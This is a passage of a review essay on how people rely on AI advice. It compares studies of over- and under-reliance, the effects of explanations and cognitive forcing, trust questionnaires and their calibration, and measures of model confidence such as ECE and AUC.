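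Because the difference was so large, even a perfectly rational decision-maker who saw both answers would do only marginally better than always following the AI. The participants did worse than that under every form of assistance, and the simplest way for them to improve would have been to accept more advice. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

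People who saw each prediction with a statement of the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw it with a heatmap of influential words. Both groups lost about the same amount of performance by following the AI too often or too rarely, but the group that knew its accuracy lost less by following it in the wrong cases. This is slightly puzzling, because a single accuracy figure applies to every review and can't show which predictions are wrong. The figure may have helped people weigh the AI's prediction against their confidence in their own judgment of each review.

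Bansal and colleagues (2021) instead made the AI about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed their results on multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI, because accuracy rose with explanations when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

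The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have. However, this reduced their accuracy very little, and most of their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Accepting extra advice does little harm if the AI is about as likely as the person to be right on those questions, or if both are wrong. Making these participants more sceptical in general would therefore have recovered few correct answers.

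The main analysis treats every case as unique, so some of the loss from "wrong cases" is unavoidable bad luck. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions, which makes the comparison between the two losses more credible.

Both experiments used AI far weaker than the models of 2026. Stronger models probably make more tasks resemble the hotel reviews, where people can add little and rejecting advice is the worse mistake.

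### When people turn down correct advice

Berger and colleagues provide much broader evidence, from ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four datasets concern medical diagnosis, three concern online reviews (including Lai and Tan's), two concern misinformation, and one concerns whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, but its accuracy ranged from 52% on news headlines to 87% on hotel reviews.

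People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answer.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody receives advice. One person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also judging independently, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure using answers from people who had judged the same cases without AI.

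In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people given advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The table shows roughly why by applying the average rates to 100 cases, 34 of which are disagreements.

| How the disagreement is settled | Right answers when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right answers when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total out of 34 |
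| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person sees the advice and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 13 | 13.0 |

The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct, about twice the rate at which people who saw its advice changed their minds. But they rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, because people tend to find the same cases difficult. On these averages, always following the AI does as well as the tie-breaker and doesn't require a second person. Much of the tree's advantage therefore seems to come from using the AI's answer more often.

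People followed the AI in about 29% of the 34 disagreements, although it was right in 62% of them. Someone who always knew which answer was right would get all 34 right. If that person could follow the AI in only 29% of disagreements, they would get 22.7 right. By this measure, people lost about 11 correct answers by accepting too little advice. They lost another 5, the gap between 22.7 and the number they actually got right, by accepting the wrong advice.

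That benchmark is unattainable, but a more modest one leads to the same conclusion. Someone who knows only the AI's past record would always follow the AI and get 21 right. Following it at random in 29% of disagreements would give 15.3. People got 17.5, so they chose cases better than chance, and their whole shortfall from 21 came from accepting the AI's advice too rarely. In signal detection terms, their response bias was about 0.63, while the best value for their level of discrimination was about −1.1.

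These averages combine very different situations. For the hotel reviews, people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. In an extra comparison where people also knew the AI's accuracy, they beat the tree by 6 points. For a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people could have matched or beaten the tree only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues therefore blame both too little acceptance of advice and too little ability to judge it.

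The 34% figure may also be somewhat low. In six datasets, the researchers could see whether each person switched to the AI's answer. In the other four, different people answered with and without AI, so the researchers inferred acceptance from the difference between the groups. If everyone without AI gave the same answer as the AI on a case, the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero, although there was no disagreement to resolve.

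The comparison between the tree and advice isn't entirely fair, because the tree uses a second person as a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer test might let people with advice consult a colleague when they disagree with the AI. In the five studies where the same people judged cases with and without AI, the tree outperformed advice by 8 points when the first person was a low performer and by 1.9 when they were a high performer. But the tree did worse than advice when the tie-breaker was a low performer.

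The tree also does about 12 points worse when the AI is wrong. This could cancel out the advantage if accepting an AI's error is two or three times as bad as rejecting its correct answer.

### How this fits with warnings about over-reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes over-reliance as the most frequent type of error in studies of AI-assisted decisions. That seems to conflict with results in which people keep their own correct answer 80% of the time, but much of the conflict disappears when the same decisions are scored with different formulas.

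The AI is wrong in 23 of 100 average cases from the ten datasets. In ten of those 23, people had already given the same wrong answer, and in the other 13 they give up a right answer about 2.6 times. If people always keep answers the AI agrees with, they end up wrong in 12.6 of the 23 cases, a correctness-only over-reliance rate of 55%. They also reject correct advice about 13.9 times, but that is only 18% of the 77 cases where the AI is right, which is their under-reliance rate.

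People make about five times as many errors by rejecting correct advice as by giving up right answers, even though the rates suggest that over-reliance is the larger problem. Most of the over-reliance rate comes from the ten errors that people shared with the AI from the start. Discouraging people from following the AI wouldn't remove those errors, but getting them to re-examine answers the AI agrees with might.

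Rates can mislead about which error is more common, even when participants give no first answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice, participants accepted 61% of wrong recommendations and rejected 28% of correct ones. But the AI was right in 75% of cases, so rejecting correct advice caused 20.8 errors per 100 decisions, while accepting wrong advice caused 15.3.

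Asking people to answer before they see the advice can also make them stick to their first answer, which might explain some of their reluctance to accept advice. It probably doesn't explain all of that reluctance, because the pattern appeared in every dataset, including those where people saw the advice from the start. In those datasets, however, the researchers had to infer acceptance from group averages.

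Warnings about over-reliance can still be right. People who have come to trust an AI may accept errors they would otherwise have caught, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment seem to have done. But people who generally ignore good advice need a different remedy from people who accept almost everything.

Some warnings about overreliance come from comparing people who see explanations with people who don't. An explanation can lead people to accept more wrong advice even if they still reject too much correct advice.

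### Explanations that change acceptance

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in seven of the 12 cases. One group saw no explanation. The others saw highlights on the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, two similar images from the AI's training data, or those two images with highlights.

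The table gives the acceptance rates from this experiment and from the used-car experiment, with discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) calculated from them. The bird rates cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, while the car rates cover all cases, so the values are comparable only within each experiment.

| Experiment and explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
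| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds: none | 41% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Birds: highlights | 33% | 16% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Birds: similar images | 49% | 21% | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Birds: similar images with highlights | 50% | 27% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Cars: none | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Cars: written explanation | 75% | 62% | 0.35 | −0.49 |

RAIR was higher and RSR was lower when people saw similar images, as a change in cutoff would produce. With highlights alone, both were slightly lower than with no explanation. No type of explanation produced a higher d′ than the prediction alone.

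The evidence is stronger for the fall in RSR than for the rise in RAIR. RSR was significantly lower with similar images than with no explanation. RAIR was significantly higher with similar images than with highlights, but it was significantly higher than with no explanation only when Casolin and colleagues combined the groups without similar images. They also gave participants a rate of 50% wherever RAIR or RSR was undefined. This makes discrimination look worse than it was, so the calculated values of d′ are rough.

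In a second task, participants predicted which answer the AI would give. When the AI was wrong and the explanations were good, people who saw similar images correctly predicted its answer 34 percentage points more often than those who saw highlights. Yet similar images hadn't helped people reject wrong answers in the first task, so people may be able to predict an AI's answer without being able to tell whether it is right.

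The 2026 used-car experiment used a more recent model, GPT-5.1, which classified each asking price as reasonable or too high based on the car's photographs and specifications. When the advice included a written explanation, participants accepted 4.7 percentage points more of the correct advice and 2.3 points more of the wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations raised accuracy, but did not show that they helped people recognise errors. The increase in accuracy was statistically significant only when the advice was correct, but it didn't differ detectably from the increase when the advice was wrong. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

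The same experiment tested whether people would judge advice better if they could see that the model's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the specifications. The researchers selected the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. People were still more willing to follow the AI when the interface revealed agreement. They accepted 80% of correct advice, up from 71%, but overrode only 25% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%.

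Revealing disagreement between the two assessments had almost no effect. This doesn't rule out that people can use disagreement as a warning, because disagreement in this study didn't mean the advice was more likely to be wrong, and participants received no feedback that could teach them what it meant. But their response to agreement shows that a display can make advice more persuasive without giving people a better reason to accept it. Both assessments came from the same model, so they might have shared the same errors.

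### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to change what the AI does. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort 20 short news items into three categories, giving a first answer and then a final one. People could do this with about 80% accuracy on their own. They worked with an AI that was right either 90% or 65% of the time, and they knew which.

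The AI either recommended an answer, listed evidence for and against each category, or played devil's advocate, arguing against the person's first answer even when it agreed with that answer. Playing devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, as might be expected if people had simply become less willing to accept what the AI supported.

Listing evidence on each category was more promising. Ma and colleagues found that when the AI was 65% accurate, listing the evidence reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is hard to explain by a general change in people's willingness to accept advice. When the AI was 90% accurate, however, people made more accurate decisions if it simply recommended an answer.

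This is weak evidence that people became better at judging advice. The version that listed evidence highlighted two likely categories but recommended neither, so people may have solved the problem better without deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Each condition had only slightly more than 20 people, and final accuracy with the weaker AI was not significantly higher than with ordinary recommendations.

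*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can use the AI's help, for example by making them wait for an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced reliance on incorrect predictions but also on correct ones. The 2021 study also found that people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A product team that chose the interface users rated highest could therefore choose one that led to worse decisions.

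Requiring people to answer before they see an AI's prediction is a form of cognitive forcing. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking participants to predict whether offenders would be arrested again, showing them the AI's prediction either from the start or only after they had answered on their own. They found no clear difference in accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, answering first reduced the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little but slightly increased the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases.

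Cognitive forcing makes AI advice harder to accept, so it can still be the right remedy for people who accept too much of it. But it could worsen the problem if they already reject too much, as they did on average across Berger's ten datasets. A designer would need to know which way users err before using it.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, a reader can check the answer at a glance. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader can see what influenced the prediction but can't tell from the highlight whether it is correct, because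 the review might end by calling the film terrible.

In both examples, the highlights could accurately describe how the AI reached its prediction. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than whether someone can use it to check the answer. Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it contained a proof that the answer was right.

They also explain why people can't reliably use the AI's reasoning to spot its errors. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. Or it may reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and someone who notices the flaw may reject the answer. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

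Whether an explanation lets people verify an AI's answer depends on the question. A valid route drawn through a maze confirms that a route exists, but it doesn't show which of three exits has the shortest route. Fok and Weld suggest that people would benefit from seeing the shortest route to each exit, because they could then compare the routes.

They support their claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's prediction and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

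Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known, and it isn't always obvious which explanations count as verifiable. For example, they classify written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts as verifiable in one experiment, where people could interact with the AI, and as not verifiable in another. The tasks also differed in difficulty and in how accurate people and the AI were, so verification may not be the only reason for the different results.

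Vasconcelos and colleagues provide experimental evidence for part of the claim. They start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, people answering a question about a passage could read either the passage or an equally demanding explanation, so it isn't surprising that some just accepted the AI's answer.

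In five experiments with 731 people in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort needed to solve mazes, the effort needed to check a simulated AI's explanations, and the payment for correct answers. For easy mazes, people accepted as many wrong AI answers with explanations as without them. As the mazes became harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking one took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did larger payments.

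In the final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand or the task was hard. This supports the idea that people choose how much effort to put in, and that over-reliance isn't an unavoidable result of how people think.

These experiments measured over-reliance, so they don't show on their own that people became better at judging advice. A larger payment might simply persuade more people to solve the maze themselves. But a route that people can trace also gives them a reason to accept a correct answer, so it is more plausible here than with the highlights on hotel reviews that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

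A decision-theoretic reply is that verification may not be the only way explanations help people use information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman proved in 2025 that explanations are worthless to a perfectly rational user. Their proof applies even to the maze, because the route is already there for anyone able to find it, and drawing it saves effort without adding information. Other explanations may help real people for the same reason, if they show people something in the case that they would otherwise overlook.

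People may also lack information that the perfectly rational user has, such as how the AI's accuracy varies between cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should convey how the AI's recommendations relate to the right answers, not only how the AI produces them. In the hundred-case example, the user can reach the benchmark of 84 right answers without checking any recommendations if she knows how the AI's accuracy compares with her own in typical and unusual cases.

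## Whether stated trust tracks reliability and predicts behaviour

Researchers usually test whether people have a realistic view of a system by asking how much they trust it. The answers can show calibration only if they can be compared with the system's performance, and they matter for reliance only if people act on the trust they report.

### What the questionnaires measure

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7, for example that it is reliable or that it is deceptive. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust, 16 of which used this questionnaire. Researchers have since written questionnaires specifically for AI. One of these, the Trust in AI Scale, has 30 items on qualities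 such as a system's ability, integrity and transparency.

Averaging such items mixes opinions about accuracy with opinions about other things. Someone who thinks a system is nearly always right but doubts its makers' motives might score the same as someone who thinks it is well meant but often wrong. Many questionnaires have subscales for this reason, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyse them separately.

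| Instrument | What people rate | Comparable with an accuracy figure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jian and colleagues' questionnaire | 12 statements, from 1 to 7 | No |
| Trust in AI Scale | 30 items, from 1 to 5 | No |
| Single trust rating | How much they trust the AI, often from 0 to 10 | Not directly, since 7 out of 10 need not mean 70% |
| Estimated accuracy | The share of answers they expect to be right | Yes, for the same cases and standard of success |

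Researchers sometimes rescale a questionnaire to run from 0 to 1 and compare it with the AI's accuracy. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK who had used an AI that assessed skin lesions for melanoma. Their average on the Trust in AI Scale was 3.89 out of 5. The researchers converted 1 to 0 and 5 to 1, which makes the average about 0.72. Dividing by 5 would make it about 0.78. If the AI were right 75% of the time, the first method would indicate under-trust and the second over-trust.

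Asking people whether their trust in a system is calibrated doesn't establish whether it is, because someone who greatly overestimates the system will usually believe that their trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used such a question because the study had no measure of the system's performance.

The wording of a trust question also determines which performance figure is relevant. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) distinguishes questions about a single answer from questions about the system in general. A doctor may trust a diagnostic program overall and still doubt its latest diagnosis. The program's overall accuracy is a reasonable benchmark for her general trust, but not for her trust in that diagnosis.

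### Three ways to score the match

Researchers most often vary a system's reliability and test whether people trust the more reliable version more. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this shows only relative trust, because people could tell the two versions apart and still overestimate both. Even a tiny difference in trust can be statistically significant. Suppose 150 people rate their trust in a system that is right 60% of the time, another 150 rate one that is right 90% of the time, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 13 points out of 100. A three-point difference between the groups' average ratings would be statistically significant.

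Another method is to have the same person use a system at several levels of reliability and correlate their trust with its reliability. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) had people screen bags for dangerous objects with a fictitious automated aid whose accuracy they varied. They measured *trust sensitivity*, essentially the resolution of each person's trust. This measure comes closer to the definition of calibration, but Merritt and colleagues caution that highly sensitive people might overreact to changes in reliability and make worse decisions.

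A correlation can't detect overreaction or underreaction to differences in reliability, because it doesn't measure how much a person's ratings change. If three systems are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, someone who expects 69%, 70% and 71% has a correlation of 1 between expected and actual accuracy, and so does someone who expects 40%, 70% and 100%. With only two levels of reliability, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless the person gives both the same rating.

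The third method is to calculate the *signed error*, the difference between a person's estimate of the system's accuracy and its actual accuracy. Positive and negative errors cancel out when researchers average them over people or types of cases.

The user in the hundred-case example would pass all three tests, because she expects more of the AI in typical cases and her errors cancel out. But acting on her estimates would give her four fewer right answers than acting on accurate ones. Averaging the sizes of her errors, regardless of direction, would reveal the problem, since her estimates are off by about 10 points per case.

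### Whether trust follows reliability

People generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, according to Wischnewski and colleagues. Some of the studies they reviewed also found that people trusted poor systems too much and good systems too little. This could mean that people notice differences in reliability but underestimate them. The rating scale could also explain part of the pattern, since people who avoid its ends will seem to over-trust poor systems and under-trust good ones, whatever they believe.

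People's expectations of automation affect how they adjust their trust when its reliability changes. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 60% to 80% for one group, fell from 100% to 80% for another and stayed at 80% for the third. According to Wischnewski and colleagues' summary, people who expected a lot from automation were more sensitive to changes in reliability, and they adjusted their trust more appropriately than others when reliability rose, but not when it fell.

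Attempts to improve calibration have had mixed results. Showing people a system's confidence or updating them on its reliability helped in some studies but not in others, and sometimes added to their workload. Feedback on performance helped in several studies, including Merritt's, but had no effect in another. The evidence comes from a narrow range of settings. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and only two concerned medicine, partly because many medical studies tried to raise trust without checking whether that trust was warranted.

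Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about an AI's limitations would help them judge its predictions. Participants saw 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it. For each prediction, they rated their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

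Only the warning about limitations had a fairly consistent effect. The researchers compared each measure with six performance figures, including accuracy, precision (the share of melanoma predictions that were right) and recall (the share of melanomas the AI detected). People who received the warning differed from those who saw no examples in how closely their trust ratings matched the AI's performance on three of the six figures, and in how closely their accuracy estimates matched it on four. Once the researchers controlled for differences between participants, such as their general readiness to trust AI, the Trust in AI Scale showed no reliable effect.

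The set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the distance between case-by-case trust and the AI's performance, while the introductory information accounted for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants seem to have noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

That doesn't follow from the 31%. Even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70, the distance between trust and performance would have varied between sets of cases, because the AI performed better on some sets than others. The ratings are better evidence. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in case-by-case trust, but only 0.2% of the variation in general trust, as measured by the questionnaire. People therefore adjusted their trust in individual predictions somewhat in response to what they saw, but barely changed their general trust.

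Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, probably because participants never learned which predictions were right. They could compare a prediction with their own impression of the lesion, but most had little basis for judging lesions.

Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so trust ratings may add little to accuracy estimates. Researchers might therefore replace the trust rating with an accuracy estimate, which has a natural benchmark. However, using similar sliders to give all three ratings for the same prediction may also have encouraged participants to give similar answers. The high correlations also don't show that trust and expected accuracy would be as close where people have other reasons for unease, such as with a surgical robot.

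Whether trust appeared calibrated also depended on the benchmark. Case-by-case trust came closest to the accuracy participants had experienced, while scores on the general questionnaire came closest to recall. Ventura and colleagues doubt that people intuitively tracked either figure and suggest that the matches may be due to chance. There were six benchmarks, so a match with one of them is weak evidence of calibration.

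### Whether people act on their trust

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared people's answers to a trust questionnaire with their decisions. They gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents that the AI had used. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. On average, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

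People who reported more trust used the AI's verdicts more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.425. Trust explained 18% of the variation between people in how often they used the AI. The relationship is probably stronger than this, because chance variation over only eight decisions tends to weaken the measured correlation. People with more trust also relied more on the AI's explanations (0.26) and less on the underlying documents (−0.29).

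Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same experiment with the same numbers, but calls what the questionnaire measured "subjective reliance" where the earlier version calls it trust. The new name is partly justified, because the questionnaire covers people's intentions as well as their beliefs. But it changes the meaning of the result, because a correlation between intended and actual use is less surprising than one between trust and use.

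Both versions also report a negative correlation between trust and use of the AI in each of the three groups that saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall correlation of 0.425, because the groups didn't differ significantly in trust or in how often they used the AI. The three correlations average −0.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of the documents, so they may come from that analysis.

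Even if the overall figure is right, it doesn't show that trust led people to use the AI. Participants completed the questionnaire after their eight decisions, so some may have inferred their trust from what they had just done. The figure also doesn't show whether their trust was appropriate. Half the verdicts were wrong, so someone who trusted the AI completely and used every verdict would have followed four wrong ones.

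Srinivasan and Thomason dealt with the problem of timing by asking participants to rate their trust in the AI before each decision. Members of the public answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses, all in the two-step design. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with what participants did on the next problem.

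Doctors' trust in the AI predicted which kind of mistake they were more likely to make. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses in cases where they had initially disagreed with it, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. This pattern could arise if doctors were generally more willing to accept advice when their trust was higher, even if they were no better or worse at judging it.

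Across the three groups in the study, trust correlated with switching to the AI's answer at between 0.80 and 0.95. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.425 in the fact-checking experiment, because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated trust ratings with the average switch rate across all decisions at each rating. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, and all eleven ratings are equally common. The ratings then have a correlation of 1 with the average switch rate at each rating, but only 0.25 with individual decisions. In this example, trust makes a large difference to how often people switch, but it's a poor guide to what someone will do in a particular case.

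Even if trust predicts how readily people follow an AI, users who estimate its accuracy more closely do not necessarily make better decisions. In the hundred-case example, someone who underestimated the AI by 10 points made the same choices as someone with accurate estimates. A user whose own accuracy is 69.5% might estimate the AI's at 69% when it is actually 70%, and so wrongly rely on herself, though this would lower her accuracy by only half a percentage point.

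Greater trust can also improve results without being well calibrated. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who thought well of a face-matching system gained more accuracy from using it. If the system was more accurate than they were, following it more would have helped even those who greatly overestimated it. The researchers also asked for these opinions only at the end, so people may have thought well of the system because it had helped them.

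### Whether researchers need to ask about trust at all

Some researchers infer trust from behaviour instead of using a questionnaire, which they consider more objective. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that scored calibration by comparing people's reliance on a system with an ideal level of reliance. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, for example, participants could check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate them to an automated aid. Depending on the aid's reliability, delegating 18 images might count as over-trust and delegating only 10 as under-trust.

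Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way. Researchers typically test either one by changing how trustworthy a system is and recording how often people follow it. A study that measures trust this way can't show whether trust affects reliance, because it has only measured reliance.

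Someone who wants to know only whether people make good decisions may reasonably ignore stated trust. If researchers know which advice a person accepted and whether it was right, a trust rating adds nothing to the score.

A trust rating can still help explain the score. Jensen's participants earned credit for speed as well as accuracy, so someone who delegated many images may have wanted to save time. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, which treats trust as observable choice, acknowledges this problem and suggests multiplying a person's expected success by a factor for how much they want to do the task themselves. Suppose a person would succeed 80% of the time and an automated system 70%. Choosing the system looks like over-trust, but with a factor of 0.8, the person's adjusted figure is 64% and the choice looks sensible. Researchers can't tell from the choice alone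 whether the person overestimated the system or wanted to save effort, but a trust rating might help them do so.

According to Wischnewski and colleagues, Lee and Moray found that persistent faults in a system reduced operators' trust but not their performance, apparently because the operators worked harder to compensate. A manager who looked only at performance would have missed faults that the operators had noticed.

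Srinivasan and Thomason provide more direct evidence that trust ratings can be useful. They had the AI give reasons its answer might be wrong only when a person rated their trust above 8 out of 10. In those high-trust cases, over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Giving such reasons every time generally helped less. They also tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI, but couldn't accurately identify when trust was low or high.

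This suggests that ratings contain information that is hard to recover from behaviour. It doesn't quite show that the trust rating made the intervention work, because people may pay more attention to warnings they see less often, and the experiment had no group that saw the same number of warnings at random times.

In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose measuring trust, reliance and capability separately but on comparable scales. They designed a game in which players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and choose what percentage to give to a robot. The robot can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, and the game pauses regularly for players to report how much they trust it. This would let researchers distinguish players who misjudge the robot from those who judge it correctly but delegate the wrong amount.

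However, the right number of pieces to delegate needn't match the robot's capability. The belt runs at a speed that lets a player working alone sort 80 pieces out of 100. Suppose she sorts every piece she keeps, as long as she keeps no more than 80. She should then hand over 20 pieces whether the robot is 20%, 50% or 80% capable, because it is never better than she is with the pieces she can handle. With the 50% robot, she would score 80 + 10 = 90. If she matched her reliance to its capability and handed over 50 pieces, she would score 50 + 25 = 75.

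The case for measuring attitudes is strongest when there are no separate decisions to score. A passenger in a self-driving car can't accept or reject each turn of the wheel, and a company deciding whether to buy a tool has no record of its staff using it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance particularly when a system is too complex for people to understand fully, as is often the case when they first decide whether to use it.

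*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a conventional dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions. Only the chatbot used AI, so the researchers couldn't compare how often people accepted AI recommendations from each tool. Instead, they asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. This is a sensible way to learn which tool people would prefer to use, but it doesn't show whether their preference is justified.

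*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that people's assessment of the balance between trust and capability explains how they use automation better than an objective measurement does. In one of its examples, a driver prepares to take over because she expects a takeover request from the car. Her expectation explains her behaviour, but checking whether it is well calibrated requires measuring how often the request comes when she expects it.

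A company choosing a tool could therefore ask staff how willing they are to use it and, separately, how often they expect the tool and themselves to be right on a set of real cases. It could check those estimates in a trial before buying. If staff are keen to use the tool but expect 95% accuracy when it achieves 75%, the company has reason to train them or be cautious. If they correctly expect 75% and still don't want it, they probably object to something other than its accuracy, perhaps the extra work or what happens to their data.

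## Whether well-calibrated model confidence produces well-calibrated trust

Many AI systems give a confidence level with each answer, which could save users from working out the system's accuracy from experience. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if the model is right in 80% of the cases where it gives 80%, and likewise for other levels. Calibrated trust is a property of the user, who can have it without seeing the model's confidence, just as a model can be calibrated even if nobody looks at the numbers. Designers often hope that calibrated confidence will produce calibrated trust.

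### Calibrated confidence and informative confidence

Researchers usually measure the calibration of a model's confidence with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort its answers into bins by confidence, for example from 70% to 80%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

**ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × |average confidence − accuracy|)**

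Perfectly calibrated confidence, with an ECE of 0, can still fail to show which answers are more likely to be wrong. In the hundred-case example, a model that gives 80% for every case has an ECE of 0 because it is right in 80 of them, but the user learns nothing about which answers to doubt. A model that gives 90% for typical cases and 57% for unusual ones also has an ECE of 0, and its confidence tells the user to doubt the unusual cases more. The AUC captures this difference by measuring how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

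The table compares four models that give the same hundred answers with different confidence. As before, the user follows either her own judgment or the AI's, whichever she expects to be more accurate, but here she can't tell typical cases from unusual ones herself.

| Model's confidence (typical / unusual) | ECE | AUC | Correct final answers if she takes the confidence literally | Correct final answers if she knows what the confidence means |
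| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% / 57% | 0 | 0.72 | 84 | 84 |
| 83% / 73% | 0.10 | 0.72 | 80 | 84 |
| 95% / 95% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 80 | 80 |

The model that gives 83% and 73% is miscalibrated, but a user who learned how often it is right at each confidence level would lose no information. The same learning would not help with the model that always gives 95%. The ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are binned. If a single bin covered 70% to 90%, the first model's errors would cancel out and its ECE would be 0.

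All these scores assume that the user reads the model's confidence and acts on it. A real user might ignore it, misread it or overestimate her own accuracy, so neither the ECE nor the AUC determines what she will believe or do.

### From the model's probability to the user's belief

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of each answer letter. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), these probabilities are well calibrated for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. But chatbot users usually see only the text, which may not express the same confidence.

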